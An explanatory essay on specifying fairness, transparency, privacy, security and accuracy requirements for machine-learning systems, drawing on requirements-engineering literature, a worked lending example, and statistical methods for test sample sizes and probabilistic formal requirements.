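# Specifying Fairness, Transparency, Privacy and Security Requirements for Machine-Learning Systems

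## What is a non-functional requirement, and what does machine learning change?

Requirements engineering is the part of system development in which people work out what a system must do and how well, and write this down in a form that can be checked. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) defines its purpose as understanding what stakeholders want and reducing the risk of delivering a system that does not provide it. A stakeholder is anyone who influences the requirements or is affected by the system. The stakeholders in lending software include the bank that pays for it and the applicants it turns down.

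Engineers elicit requirements by interviewing people, reading documents and studying existing systems. They specify the requirements by writing them down systematically, then manage them by tracking changes and which part of the product meets each requirement. They also validate the written requirements by confirming that they match what stakeholders need, and verify the finished system by confirming that it does what the requirements demand. A system can pass verification and still fail to meet stakeholders' needs if the written requirements don't match those needs.

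### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

In everyday use, "requirement" covers almost anything a customer asks for. The software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave gave the word a stricter sense. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) develops this sense through the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The turnstile has a barrier, a coin slot and an electric lock, and software controls when it locks.

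The zoo wants the number of entries never to exceed the number of payments. This is a requirement, a condition on the world outside the computer that anyone can state without mentioning software. The computer cannot act on it directly because it gets no signal when a visitor enters. It does get a signal when a coin drops and another when someone pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. A specification describes the software's behaviour using only the signals that pass between the computer and the world, in this case something like "keep the barrier locked unless coins outnumber pushes". Software that follows this specification meets the requirement if two assumptions about the environment hold, namely that nobody can push a locked barrier and that nobody enters without pushing.

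Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote the relation as

$$E, S \vdash R$$

where $E$ stands for the assumptions about the environment, $S$ for the specification and $R$ for the requirement. The sign $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows from the other two by reasoning alone, with no further knowledge of the world. If $E$ is false, flawless software can still fail.

*Gathering Requirements*, a lecture from Carnegie Mellon University's course Machine Learning in Production, uses Lufthansa flight 2904 as an example. The requirement was that reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, should work only on the ground. Software cannot directly sense whether a plane is on the ground, so the designers specified that either 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots would count. On a wet runway, the wheels did not turn as the designers had assumed.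 The software overrode the pilot's attempt to engage reverse thrust, as specified, and the plane ran off the runway.

### Attributes, constraints and fit criteria

Jackson was writing mainly about functional requirements, which state what a system does. Non-functional requirements (NFRs) cover everything else, but for decades researchers could not agree on what that included. Glinz (2007), in *On Non-Functional Requirements*, compared thirteen sources and found that two never defined the term and the others conflicted over nearly every word they used. He defines an NFR as "an attribute of or a constraint on a system". An attribute concerns either performance (timing, speed, volume, throughput) or a specific quality such as reliability, usability or security. A constraint limits the possible solutions beyond what the functions and attributes already require, as when a law forbids a lender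 to use certain data.

The wording of an NFR decides how anyone can check it. Glinz took one security concern and wrote it in three ways:

- The system shall prevent any unauthorised access to the customer data.
- The probability that an unauthorised person gets at the data shall be below $10^{-5}$.
- The database shall grant access only to users who have identified themselves by user name and password.

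A tester cannot verify the first sentence directly and has to rely on judgement, prototypes or a derived measure. The tester has to measure the second. The third describes a function, which the tester can try out. It is also the easiest to satisfy without achieving the original aim, because a thief with a stolen password would pass the password check.

Response time is a simple example of how to make a vague quality testable. Two testers could disagree about whether a system meets the requirement "The loan application page shall respond quickly." They could settle the question if the requirement were "With 500 people using the site at once, at least 95 of every 100 applicants shall see a confirmation within two seconds of pressing the button." This version includes a fit criterion, a measurable test of whether a requirement is met. It specifies the quantity, the threshold, the conditions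 of measurement and the share of cases that may miss the threshold.

Performance is easier to specify than many other qualities because everyone already accepts seconds as the unit. Glinz pointed out that other qualities have no generally agreed measure, so stakeholders must agree on how to measure them before they can debate a target value.

### A lender's model

A lender might want to predict which applicants will repay a loan. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule, such as "refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income". In machine learning, engineers collect training data, here records of past loans with each borrower's details and the outcome. They then run a learning algorithm that adjusts the numbers in a formula until its predictions fit those outcomes. The fitted formula is called the model, and often nobody can tell what rule it follows by reading it.

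To estimate how the model will do on new people, the engineers hold back some records as test data. The algorithm never sees these, and the engineers compare the model's predictions with what the borrowers did. Suppose the test data hold 1,000 borrowers, of whom 900 repaid. A confusion matrix sorts them by outcome and prediction (the figures are invented):

| | Model predicts repayment | Model predicts default | Total |
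|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower repaid | 810 (true positives) | 90 (false negatives) | 900 |
| Borrower defaulted | 40 (false positives) | 60 (true negatives) | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means a prediction of repayment. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is (810 + 60) / 1,000, or 87%. A model that predicts repayment for everybody would score 90% but catch no defaulters, so high accuracy can hide a complete failure to detect one class. A data scientist gave the same warning to Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, and suggested using recall instead, which is the share of the cases in a class that the model correctly identifies.

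Even a recall requirement has to specify which class it applies to. For defaults, the lender's model has a recall of 60% and the useless model 0%. For repayments, the useless model again scores higher, with 100% against 90% for the lender's model.

Precision, by contrast, is the share of the model's predictions for a class that are correct. For defaults, it is 60 / 150, or 40%. Only 10% of all borrowers default, so a borrower whom the model flags is four times as likely to default as one picked at random, but a customer who sees the 40% figure might reject it immediately. The factor of four is called lift. Another of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees preferred to quote lift because most people do not realise that precision depends on how common the class is.

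The two kinds of error also harm different parties. The 40 false positives cost the lender money, while the 90 false negatives are applicants who would be refused loans they would have repaid. A requirement of "at least 87% accuracy" counts both kinds of error equally.

### Model, data and system

In *Non-functional requirements for machine learning*, Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2023) say that engineers can define or measure an NFR over the model, the data or the whole system. The lender might require its data to span at least five years, as regulation did for the loan-loss models that one of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees built. It might require the model to predict default for no more than 10% of the borrowers who repay. The system also includes the web form, the staff who review doubtful cases, the letter that goes to a refused applicant, and the cut-off that turns a predicted probability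 of repayment into a decision. If the lender raises the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9, it approves fewer people, so a requirement on approvals can fail even though the model has not changed.

Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, divided the system more finely. They separated the learning algorithm from the model it produces, and the model from its results, and considered which qualities make sense for each part. They judged that fairness applies to every part, and transparency to every part except the training data. This was a first estimate based on experience and a sample of abstracts. The exception is open to doubt, because a regulator could well want to know where the lender's loan records came from.

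### Three senses of "probabilistic"

People often call learned models probabilistic, and the word covers three separate facts.

One change machine learning brings is that errors occur at a rate. The lender's model may be deterministic, returning the same prediction for the same application every time, but nobody can say in advance which applicants it will misjudge, only that it misjudges about 13 in 100 of some population. It matters which population that is. The target population, meaning the cases on which the deployed system is meant to work, is everyone who will apply. But the test data include only people to whom the lender once gave a loan, because nobody else had the chance to repay one.

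The same input can also produce different outputs. A language model writes text one fragment at a time and usually chooses each fragment partly at random, so two requests for the same refusal letter produce different letters. Training can also involve chance, so two training runs on the same loan records may produce models that give different results for some applicants.

Finally, rates change over time. In a recession, people with the same income and debts as last year's borrowers default more often, so the error rate rises even though the model hasn't changed. Engineers call this drift. Vogelsang and Borg concluded that validation has to continue during operation, and that the requirements should state when to retrain. The Carnegie Mellon lecture adds that adversaries can break old assumptions on purpose, as an applicant might after learning which answers raise the score. Assumptions can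 also break through feedback loops, in which the system's own decisions change the world it works in.

Each of these needs a different check. A larger test sample gives a more precise estimate of the error rate but does not show whether that rate will hold next year. Repeated runs on the same input reveal random variation, while detecting drift requires measurement after release.

Jackson and Zave required a specification to mention only what the machine shares with the world, and to depend only on events that have already happened. "Approve the applicants who will repay" breaks both rules. In the zoo example, a physical lock closed the gap between what the computer could sense and what the customer wanted. The lender has only a statistical pattern in past loans to close that gap, and researchers dispute whether a statement about rates can count as a specification.

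### Fairness, transparency, privacy and security

Fairness is one of the four qualities that cause the most trouble here. For the lender, it means that decisions do not disadvantage people on grounds that law or society rejects. Every model that sorts people discriminates in the literal sense of telling them apart, so Vogelsang and Borg define a fair model as one that draws only the distinctions society and the law accept. Someone then has to list the protected attributes, which are the personal characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, on which decisions should not discriminate. The list depends on how the model is used. One interviewee noted that a medical model may need to use both sex and ethnicity.

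Transparency means that the people who need information about the system, its data and its decisions can get it. Explainability is narrower. It means that a particular audience can be helped to understand a particular aspect of the system's behaviour, such as why it refused a given applicant. Usage varies, and in their 2022 paper Habibullah and colleagues define transparency as how far a user can infer why the system made a decision, which is close to what we call explainability here.

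Privacy means that the system does not expose or misuse personal information. Securing the database is not enough to protect privacy in a machine-learning system, because the model retains traces of the records it was trained on. If a borrower withdraws consent, the lender can delete their record from the database, but one data scientist told Vogelsang and Borg that it is hard to remove a person's influence on the model without retraining it.

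Glinz's glossary defines security as protection against unauthorised access or use, together with unobstructed access for legitimate users. Attackers can exploit a learned model without stealing a password, either by writing an application that the model misclassifies or by adding false records to the training data.

### The 2019 papers

RE4AI is requirements engineering for systems that contain AI. Before 2019, most work combining the two fields instead used machine learning to do requirements tasks, such as sorting requirements into categories. Three papers published in 2019 set the agenda for RE4AI.

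Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, for about an hour each. One complained that customers do not understand the performance measures. Another, who worked on creditworthiness, said that his team often uses only models it can explain, and that customers usually accept the loss of predictive power. There was also a legal problem in the interviews. European data protection law ties the use of personal data to purposes stated in advance, but a data scientist may know that only about 20 of 100 available attributes will prove useful without knowing which ones. If he asks for consent to use all of them, the legal department objects to the 80 he never uses. Vogelsang and Borg asked requirements engineers to learn the performance measures, to treat explainability and freedom from discrimination as quality requirements in their own right, and to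 write requirements for data as they do for code. Four interviews are enough to show that such problems exist, but judging how common they are requires the later surveys of developers.

According to Vogelsang and Borg, the requirements researcher Jennifer Horkoff found that researchers had studied individual trade-offs, such as the one between privacy and processing time, but that nobody had assembled a unified collection of non-functional requirements (NFRs) for machine learning. She called for such a collection, with old definitions revised where they no longer fit, and proposed asking machine-learning experts what they needed.

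The third paper, *Requirements Engineering Challenges in Building AI-Based Complex Systems* (Belani, Vuković and Car, 2019), draws on an informal literature review and arranges the difficulties in a grid, with columns for data, model and system and rows for the activities of requirements engineering. For elicitation, the grid lists the availability of large datasets under data and unclear regulation under system. For validation, it lists entanglement under model, meaning that any change to a learned model tends to alter everything else about it. The paper calls for a development process tailored to AI and suggests building it on goal-oriented requirements engineering, a family of methods that start from what stakeholders want to achieve and model those goals explicitly. Its review found no such method in wide use among AI developers. Many cells of the grid name a missing job role or tool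 ("data engineer needed") rather than a kind of requirement, so the grid is more useful for planning a project than for specifying what the product must do.

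## Can the behaviour of a learned model be specified at all?

With conventional software, a specification lets anyone decide whether the output for a given input is right. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses the example of tax software, where a computed return is either correct or wrong. Users would not accept software that got 98% of returns right, and a single wrong result for a valid input counts as a bug.

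Developers usually turn to machine learning because they have no specification of that kind. Nobody can write a rule that picks out pedestrians from the pixels of a photograph, and people may disagree about borderline cases. For the lender, everyone can agree on what repaying a loan means, but no rule can derive repayment from an application form because it depends on future events. In both cases, developers have examples of right answers but no general way of producing them.

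Developers also accept in advance that the model will make mistakes, so one wrong prediction does not prove that anything is broken. Kästner and colleagues write that developers would be happy with 30% correct answers for some hard problems, while for others 99% is okay but not great.

This causes trouble when several models work together. Kästner and colleagues retell a case from a 2017 paper by Nushi and colleagues about a system that wrote captions for photographs. An object detector listed the objects in the picture, a language model composed 500 candidate sentences from the list, and a ranking model chose the best one. One caption read "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the picture showed no blender. The object detector had listed a blender with low confidence, the language model had written an odd sentence about it, and the ranking model had picked that sentence. Nobody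 could say which model to fix. For another photograph, the researchers corrected the list of objects by hand and the caption got worse.

Specifications for ordinary software are usually less clear than the tax example suggests, and Kästner and colleagues concede that most are informal or unwritten. But engineers could in principle write one when needed and use it to decide who is at fault, which they cannot do for a caption.

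### Test data in place of a specification

One response is to let the test data do the job. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, wrote about automated driving, where a failure can kill someone. When developers take the training data and the test data from one collection, the two resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely either resembles the roads on which the car will drive. Kuwajima and colleagues want the customer and the developer to agree on the make-up of the test data first and collect the data afterwards. Their example combines the share of each driving condition with the performance required in it:

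| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians classified correctly | Vehicles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

If pedestrians are equally common in all four conditions, these figures average 88%. A requirement with only the overall figure would also admit a model that recognised 95% of pedestrians by day and 77.5% at night, which the breakdown rules out. The lender could break down its requirement by loan type and region in the same way.

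A list of test cases is still a poor specification on its own. A program that stored the lender's 1,000 test records and looked up each outcome would score 100% but be useless for the next applicant. The requirement has to concern the population the cases come from, with the cases as evidence about that population.

The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* describes several other things that a test score leaves out, including the reason for a correct answer. Some models for cancer prognosis learned to read the scanner's identification number, because hospitals use mobile scanners for patients too ill to move, and those patients more often have cancer. Whether this is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Relying on the scanner number may be legitimate if it will be available in use and the model is not meant to replace the judgement behind the choice of scanner. Test data cannot show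 whether the shortcut is legitimate, because using the number raises the score either way.

Test data also become less useful when developers repeatedly check the score, change the model and test again on the same cases, because they begin to fit the model to those cases. An ordinary specification remains just as useful however often programmers read it.

Another gap is the meaning of the concept itself. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi et al., 2019) proposes extracting a widely accepted benchmark for concepts such as "pedestrian" and using it to find gaps in a dataset. For pedestrians, the benchmark might include people on foot, on scooters and in wheelchairs. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the requirements researcher Daniel Berry could not see how such a list was any easier to act on or verify than a requirement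 to locate pedestrians to within half a metre. He is right that the list does not help anyone decide whether a given photograph shows a pedestrian. But it would reveal that a dataset contains no wheelchair users, which a test score computed on that dataset could not do.

Developers of language-model systems have adopted the general idea. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes requirements made up of reference datasets, scoring rubrics and thresholds. Teams test the system against these requirements throughout its life.

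### The model as a specification

Christian Kästner took a different view in his 2020 essay *Machine Learning Is Requirements Engineering*. He compared the learned model to a specification of how the system should behave, derived from examples. As Berry summarises the essay, engineering the training data is requirements work, and checking with the customer that the data produce the right behaviour is validation. The main question is then whether the model fits the need, since it has no prior document to conform to.

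This explains a kind of failure that testing cannot catch. Suppose the lender trains its model to predict missed payments in the first year, and the model does this well on fresh data. The lender then loses money on borrowers who stop paying in the third year. The code has no bugs and the error rate is as promised, but the lender chose the wrong outcome to predict. Testing on a larger sample with the same first-year labels would only confirm the good score.

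The comparison has limits. Stakeholders validate a written specification by reading it, but they can rarely read a model, so they have to try it on cases. This brings back the difficulties of choosing test data. If a model is its own specification, it also cannot violate that specification, so anyone who wants to reject the model needs a separate standard. In the shorter version of their 2021 article, Kästner and colleagues call for specifications of models, "however partial", and suggest recording a model's goals and the assumptions behind its training data.

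### Measures, acceptable values and context

In a talk, *Origins of RE for AI*, Berry described trying and failing to get from developers a specification that would determine whether an implementation was correct. He proposes that the specification consists of the measures used to evaluate the system, criteria for their acceptable values, and the facts about the system's use that justify those criteria.

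Berry illustrates this with a model that searches images for stop signs. Of 1,000 images, 200 contain a stop sign. The model returns 400 images, and 190 of them contain one. Its recall is therefore 190 / 200, or 95%, and its precision is 190 / 400, or 47.5%. Berry adds a measure he calls summarisation, the share of the input that the model removes, which is 60% here.

Whether these figures are acceptable depends on how the model's output is used. If staff are collecting pictures to train another model, they can look through the 400 images and discard the 210 wrong ones, which is much quicker than searching all 1,000. A self-driving car with the same precision would stop for more imaginary signs than real ones. Nobody would have time to check each detection, and the unnecessary stops would risk rear-end collisions.

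If the lender refused everyone its model flags, it would turn away the 90 borrowers flagged by mistake. It could instead send the 150 flagged applications to a loan officer, which would cut the number the officer has to review by 85%. But Berry's argument for human checking relies on the checker being able to recognise the right answer, as anyone can when checking whether a photograph contains a stop sign. The officer cannot tell whether an applicant will repay.

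Berry suggests basing the acceptable values on human performance. Experts classify the same images, and their average recall and precision against an agreed reference set become the thresholds. He guesses that both are about 99% for stop signs and adds that someone needs to test this. He argues that a car whose model reaches these thresholds will cause no more accidents than a human driver, and that society can accept that.

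Berry uses his measures and criteria as the specification $S$ in Jackson's relation. That is doubtful for the lender, because recall for defaults depends on later events, which Jackson and Zave's rules exclude from a specification. Berry's scheme works better as a fit criterion for a requirement. He compares it to the criteria engineers write for vague qualities such as a friendly user interface, and he leaves the final decision to engineering judgement. For example, he asks what to do with a model that narrowly misses one threshold and beats all the others. In a contract based on his scheme, the parties would have to settle that question before the tests begin.

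### Constraints known in advance

Some statements about a model's output don't need a rate. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, argue that developers often know such constraints before they collect data and should use them at every stage of development. Their driving example uses ROAD-R, a dataset of 22 videos of about eight minutes each. A model draws boxes around objects in each frame and attaches any of 41 labels to each box. The dataset's 243 requirements, written in propositional logic, restrict the permitted combinations of labels. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once.

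Researchers trained six models on these videos. A model attaches a label when its score for that label exceeds a cut-off. At every cut-off the researchers tried, at least 89% of predictions broke at least one requirement. Some of the training data also broke requirements, for instance by labelling a vehicle as both approaching and moving away.

For their medical example, Giunchiglia and colleagues trained separate models to predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes over each period from one to ten years. They used 18 items of information about people over 40 from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The risk within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five, yet with logistic regression and random forests, about 20% of patients received predictions that fell at least once as the period grew longer. With XGBoost and neural networks, more than 99% did. Random forests produced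 the fewest violations but had the lowest predictive performance at five years.

The 99% includes every patient whose predicted risk dips at any point in the ten years, however slightly, and Giunchiglia and colleagues accept that the direct harm in this example is probably limited. More importantly for specification, a checker can judge each output as right or wrong without knowing who later developed diabetes. The lender could similarly require that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the predicted chance of repayment.

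Constraints of this sort leave most of a model's behaviour unspecified. A program that gave every patient a 1% risk after one year, 2% after two and so on would satisfy the diabetes requirement but give doctors no useful information. Such constraints therefore need an accuracy requirement alongside them.

In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2023) extend partial specification to behaviour that a model will sometimes get wrong. They define a capability as a specific kind of behaviour that people expect from the model, such as recognising pedestrians in wheelchairs or coping with extreme weather. Developers list the capabilities, build a set of test cases for each, and measure the model's failure rate on each set. They can select cases from existing data, alter existing cases, generate cases from templates or collect new ones.

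The hard step is choosing test cases that represent a capability. Yang and colleagues trained 100 models to tell favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones, to explore whether capability tests help predict how a model performs on unfamiliar data. To test one capability, handling negation, they selected the reviews that contained "not" or "n't", which made up 51.6% of the reviews. Many of those can probably be classified without understanding the negation, so a low failure rate on them would be weak evidence that a model handles negation. Yang and colleagues present their results as preliminary.

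### Human perception as the standard

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) present the most fully developed attempt to derive checkable requirements from human performance. They argue that if a change to an image, such as frost, blur or altered brightness, does not affect people's ability to recognise a car, it should not affect the model's ability either.

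They first needed a common scale for different kinds of change. They took Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing score of perceived image quality that equals 1 when an altered image $x'$ looks as good as the original $x$ and falls towards 0 as it gets worse. They defined the visual change as

$$\Delta_v(x,x') = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x,x')$$

and set it to 0 when people cannot see the change or when it improves the image. They then stated two requirements. Correctness-preservation is

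$$m(f, f^*, P_{t_c}) \ge m(f, f^*, P)$$

where $f$ is the model, $f^*$ gives the true labels, $P$ is the distribution of original images and $P_{t_c}$ that of altered images whose visual change is at most $t_c$. The measure $m$ is accuracy in their experiments. The model must be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. Prediction-preservation is

$$s(f, P_{t_p}) \ge s(f, P_\varepsilon)$$

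where $s$ is the share of image pairs in which the model gives the original and the altered image the same label. The left side covers changes up to $t_p$, and the right side covers only the slightest changes, up to a small value $\varepsilon$. This requirement needs no true labels, so engineers can check it on images that nobody has classified.

A small example in the paper shows how the requirements differ. The model ResNet50 correctly classified one of three original images and two of six brightened versions. Its accuracy was one third both times, so it satisfied correctness-preservation. It kept its original answer on all three of the least altered images but on only five of all six brightened versions, so it failed prediction-preservation. The example also shows that people determine only how much change the model must tolerate. The model has to preserve its own accuracy, which may be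 poor.

Hu and colleagues found $t_c$ and $t_p$ through experiments with about 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose between "car" and "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same image. The researchers tested eight kinds of change on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using 1,000 image pairs for each kind. Five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers. The researchers then estimated the visual change at which human performance dropped by a statistically significant amount.

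For frost, the limits were 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for keeping the same answer. For contrast, they were 0.77 and 0.28, which suggests that people began to change individual answers long before their overall accuracy fell. The limits apply only to similar kinds of images. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, both frost limits were 0.61.

Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers of the time, and none satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence, which means under a test procedure that would wrongly pass a failing model at most about 5% of the time. For ResNet50 with added visual noise, estimated accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a loss of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass, the upper limit on the loss had to be zero or less, and it was

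$$0.0045 + 1.645 \times 0.0061 \approx 0.0145$$

The loss is smaller than its own standard deviation, so the data are also compatible with no loss. Hu and colleagues' figures therefore do not establish whether ResNet50 meets or breaks the requirement. The evidence of failure is much stronger for some models on the smaller images. One fell from 99.36% to 91.33% when the contrast changed. Several ImageNet models did slightly better than prediction-preservation required, but not by enough to pass with 95% confidence.

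The requirements also depend on choices that the experiment did not settle. Hu and colleagues drew each setting, such as the amount of frost, with equal probability, but they note that heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. Their data cover only car recognition, so extending the method to other tasks would take new experiments with people.

### Where the human baseline fails

People are a reasonable standard for recognising stop signs because they are nearly always right, but they are not a reasonable standard for every task. Berry mentions his son's start-up, which is developing software for medical decisions that people find difficult because of the volume of data involved. Software that matched the experts at these decisions could still miss many patients.

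An average can also conceal a high error rate for one group. Suppose people recognise 99% of all pedestrians and 99% of those who use wheelchairs. A model recognises only 60% of wheelchair users, who make up 1% of pedestrians, but 99.9% of everyone else. Its overall rate is 99.5%, which is better than the human rate even though it misses 40% of wheelchair users. Separate thresholds for each group would reveal this, but someone has to choose the groups.

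Fairness raises a deeper problem, because past human decisions may contain the unfairness that the lender wants to correct. Berry accepts what people do in practice as correct "while trying to avoid bias", so past loan decisions are a suitable standard only if that bias was avoided. Imagine that loan officers approved 80% of creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group and 60% from another. A model that copied every decision would score 100% against the officers' record and preserve the gap. The lender could instead judge the model by who repaid, but it has no repayment records for the people the officers refused.

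The rule that Hu and colleagues use for images would also fail here. Applied to lending, it would require the model's decision to stay the same whenever a change to an application left the officers' decision the same. If the officers were prejudiced, replacing an applicant's name with one more common in another ethnic group would affect their decision, so the requirement would not cover that change and the model could react to the name as well. The lender has to decide for itself which differences between applicants should not matter, because an experiment with its loan officers would only show which differences have mattered to them.

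## How is a requirement written when behaviour is probabilistic?

Suppose the lender's first draft reads "The model shall be accurate." Like "respond quickly", this has no fit criterion, because it doesn't specify what to measure, on which applicants, or what result is good enough. A checkable version has seven parts: the quantity measured, the threshold, the target population, the confidence level, the sampling method, the period of validity, and what happens on failure.

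### Rewriting "the model shall be accurate"

Accuracy is a poor measure for the lender because it counts lost customers and lost money equally. If the lender mainly worries about refusing people who would repay, it can limit the share of them for whom the model predicts default. "Repay" also needs a definition, such as going 12 months without a payment more than 90 days late. With a threshold, the draft becomes "The model shall predict default for at most 12% of people who would repay."

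"People" is still too vague, and the choice of population can change a result by several points. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Neither made a mistake, since nobody had specified the mix of animals. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so accuracy on photographs taken there would be 90.7%. The lender could define its population as everyone who applies for a personal loan of up to €20,000.

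The requirement also needs a confidence level, because the measured error rate varies from sample to sample. In the lender's test data, the model predicted default for 90 of the 900 borrowers who repaid, or 10%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the true rates compatible with a given count of errors, puts the upper limit at about 11.8% with 95% confidence. The model therefore passes a threshold of 12% but would fail one of 11%, even though its measured rate was 10%. If the lender repeated the procedure on many fresh samples, the limit would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time, but this does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of meeting the threshold.

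The sampling method is the hardest part for a lender. All 900 borrowers already had loans, so the 11.8% limit does not cover the kind of people the lender used to refuse. New data will not help if the lender refuses everyone the model flags, because it never learns which of them would have repaid, and those are the errors the requirement is meant to limit. Where the law allows it, the lender can lend to a small random sample of applicants regardless of what the model predicts. Some of them will default, so checking this requirement costs money. A lender unwilling to pay should choose a quantity it can observe, such as the default rate among approved loans.

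With a period of validity and the consequences of failure, the requirement reads:

> Among applicants for a personal loan of up to €20,000, the model shall predict default for at most 12% of those who would go 12 months without a payment more than 90 days late. The engineers shall show this with 95% confidence on a random sample of applicants who received a loan regardless of the model's prediction. The result is valid for 12 months from release, or until the lender changes its products or advertising. The lender shall not release a model that fails. If a released model stops meeting the requirement, loan officers shall decide every flagged application until a new model passes.

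### How many cases a test needs

The smallest useful test is one in which the model makes no errors at all. Imagine that the lender also uses a model to read applicants' income from scanned payslips, and requires it to be wrong on at most 1% of them. If the true error rate is above 1%, the chance of getting $n$ independent payslips all right is below $0.99^n$. The engineers want this chance to be at most 5%, so they need

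$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

which means 299 payslips. If they want to allow one error, they need 473. They have to choose between these plans before they start. A team that tests 299, finds an error and then carries on to 473 has given a bad model two chances to pass.

A test this small fails many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, gets 299 payslips right only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning a fairer test, where $p$ is the error rate the engineers expect and $p_0$ the limit:

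$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma + z_\beta\,\sigma_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = p - p^2, \quad \sigma_0^2 = p_0 - p_0^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the risk of rejecting the good model, $\beta$ is the risk of accepting one at the limit, and each $z$ is the matching value from the normal distribution (1.645 for a risk of 5%). The terms $\sigma$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of a single result at the two error rates. With $p$ at 0.5%, $p_0$ at 1% and both risks at 5%, the required sample is about 3,130 payslips. The customer cares most about $\beta$ and the supplier about $\alpha$, so a contract should specify both.

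Estimating a rate takes more data than showing that it is under a limit. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a measured rate $\hat p$ misses the true rate $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\mathbb{P}(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

An estimate within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a right-hand side of 0.05, which gives $n \ge \ln 40 / 0.0002$, or 18,445 cases. If only an upper limit matters, the factor of 2 disappears and 14,979 cases are enough.

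Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true rate is, but this generality means it requires more test cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, note that it can be quite loose when results vary little from case to case, as they do when errors are rare. For a rate near 10%, an approximation that Wiesbrock uses requires only about 3,840 cases for the same precision.

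### What a clean test does and does not show

Getting 299 payslips right is evidence only against error rates above 1%. If the lender reads 100,000 payslips a year, a 1% rate would still mean 1,000 wrong incomes. The test can also miss rare cases. If one payslip in 1,000 comes from an employer with an unusual layout, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains none. This kind of testing is impractical for very low limits. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to fail to detect a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. Showing that it meets this limit would take about 300 million independent cases without a failure.

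Engineers also test the inputs they think are most likely to break the model. This is a good way to find faults, but if they find none, they cannot estimate an error rate from the result, because they did not draw the inputs from the population.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent and come from the target population. Three hundred payslips from one employer are not independent, so they count as closer to one case than to 300. When the sample has the wrong mix, engineers can sometimes correct the result by weighting the cases, as either of Wiesbrock's testers could have done using the true ratio of cats to dogs. Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing altogether. If the lender has no outcomes for self-employed applicants because it always refused them, none of the bounds it calculates apply to them, however many salaried borrowers it adds to the sample.

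### Probabilities in a formal language

Engineers of aircraft and spacecraft often want requirements that software can analyse, which means translating them into logic. Few people can write such logic without mistakes. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English and translates them into logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, December 2025) extends FRET to cover probabilities.

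A requirement in the extended language has up to seven fields, in this order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. One example concerns software that watches for runway incursions, such as a vehicle driving onto the runway:

> whenever incursion RunwayIntrusionDetector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy incursionDetected

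("Incursion" replaces a variable name here, and a tick is one time step.) There is no scope field, so the requirement applies at all times. A scope such as "in takeoff mode" would restrict it. FRET translates the sentence into a probabilistic temporal logic called PCTL*:

$$P_{\ge 1}\big[\,G\,(\textit{incursion} \Rightarrow P_{>0.9999}[\,F^{\le 10}\,\textit{incursionDetected}\,])\,\big]$$

$G$ means "at every point in time" and $F^{\le 10}$ means "at some point within the next 10 steps". $P$ with a subscript limits the probability of the expression in brackets. The whole formula means that, with probability 1, every incursion is followed by a greater than 99.99% chance of detection within 10 steps.

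Mavridou and colleagues considered other places for the probability field. Putting it at the start of the sentence would make it apply to the whole conditional, "if there is an incursion, the software detects it". A conditional is true whenever its first half is false, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. If incursions happen on one flight in 20,000, a detector that never works would satisfy the conditional on 99.995% of flights and pass. Putting the field just before the response also fails, because the response is either true or false at any given moment, so its probability can only be 1 or 0. Putting the field before the timing makes the probability cover only what happens after an incursion.

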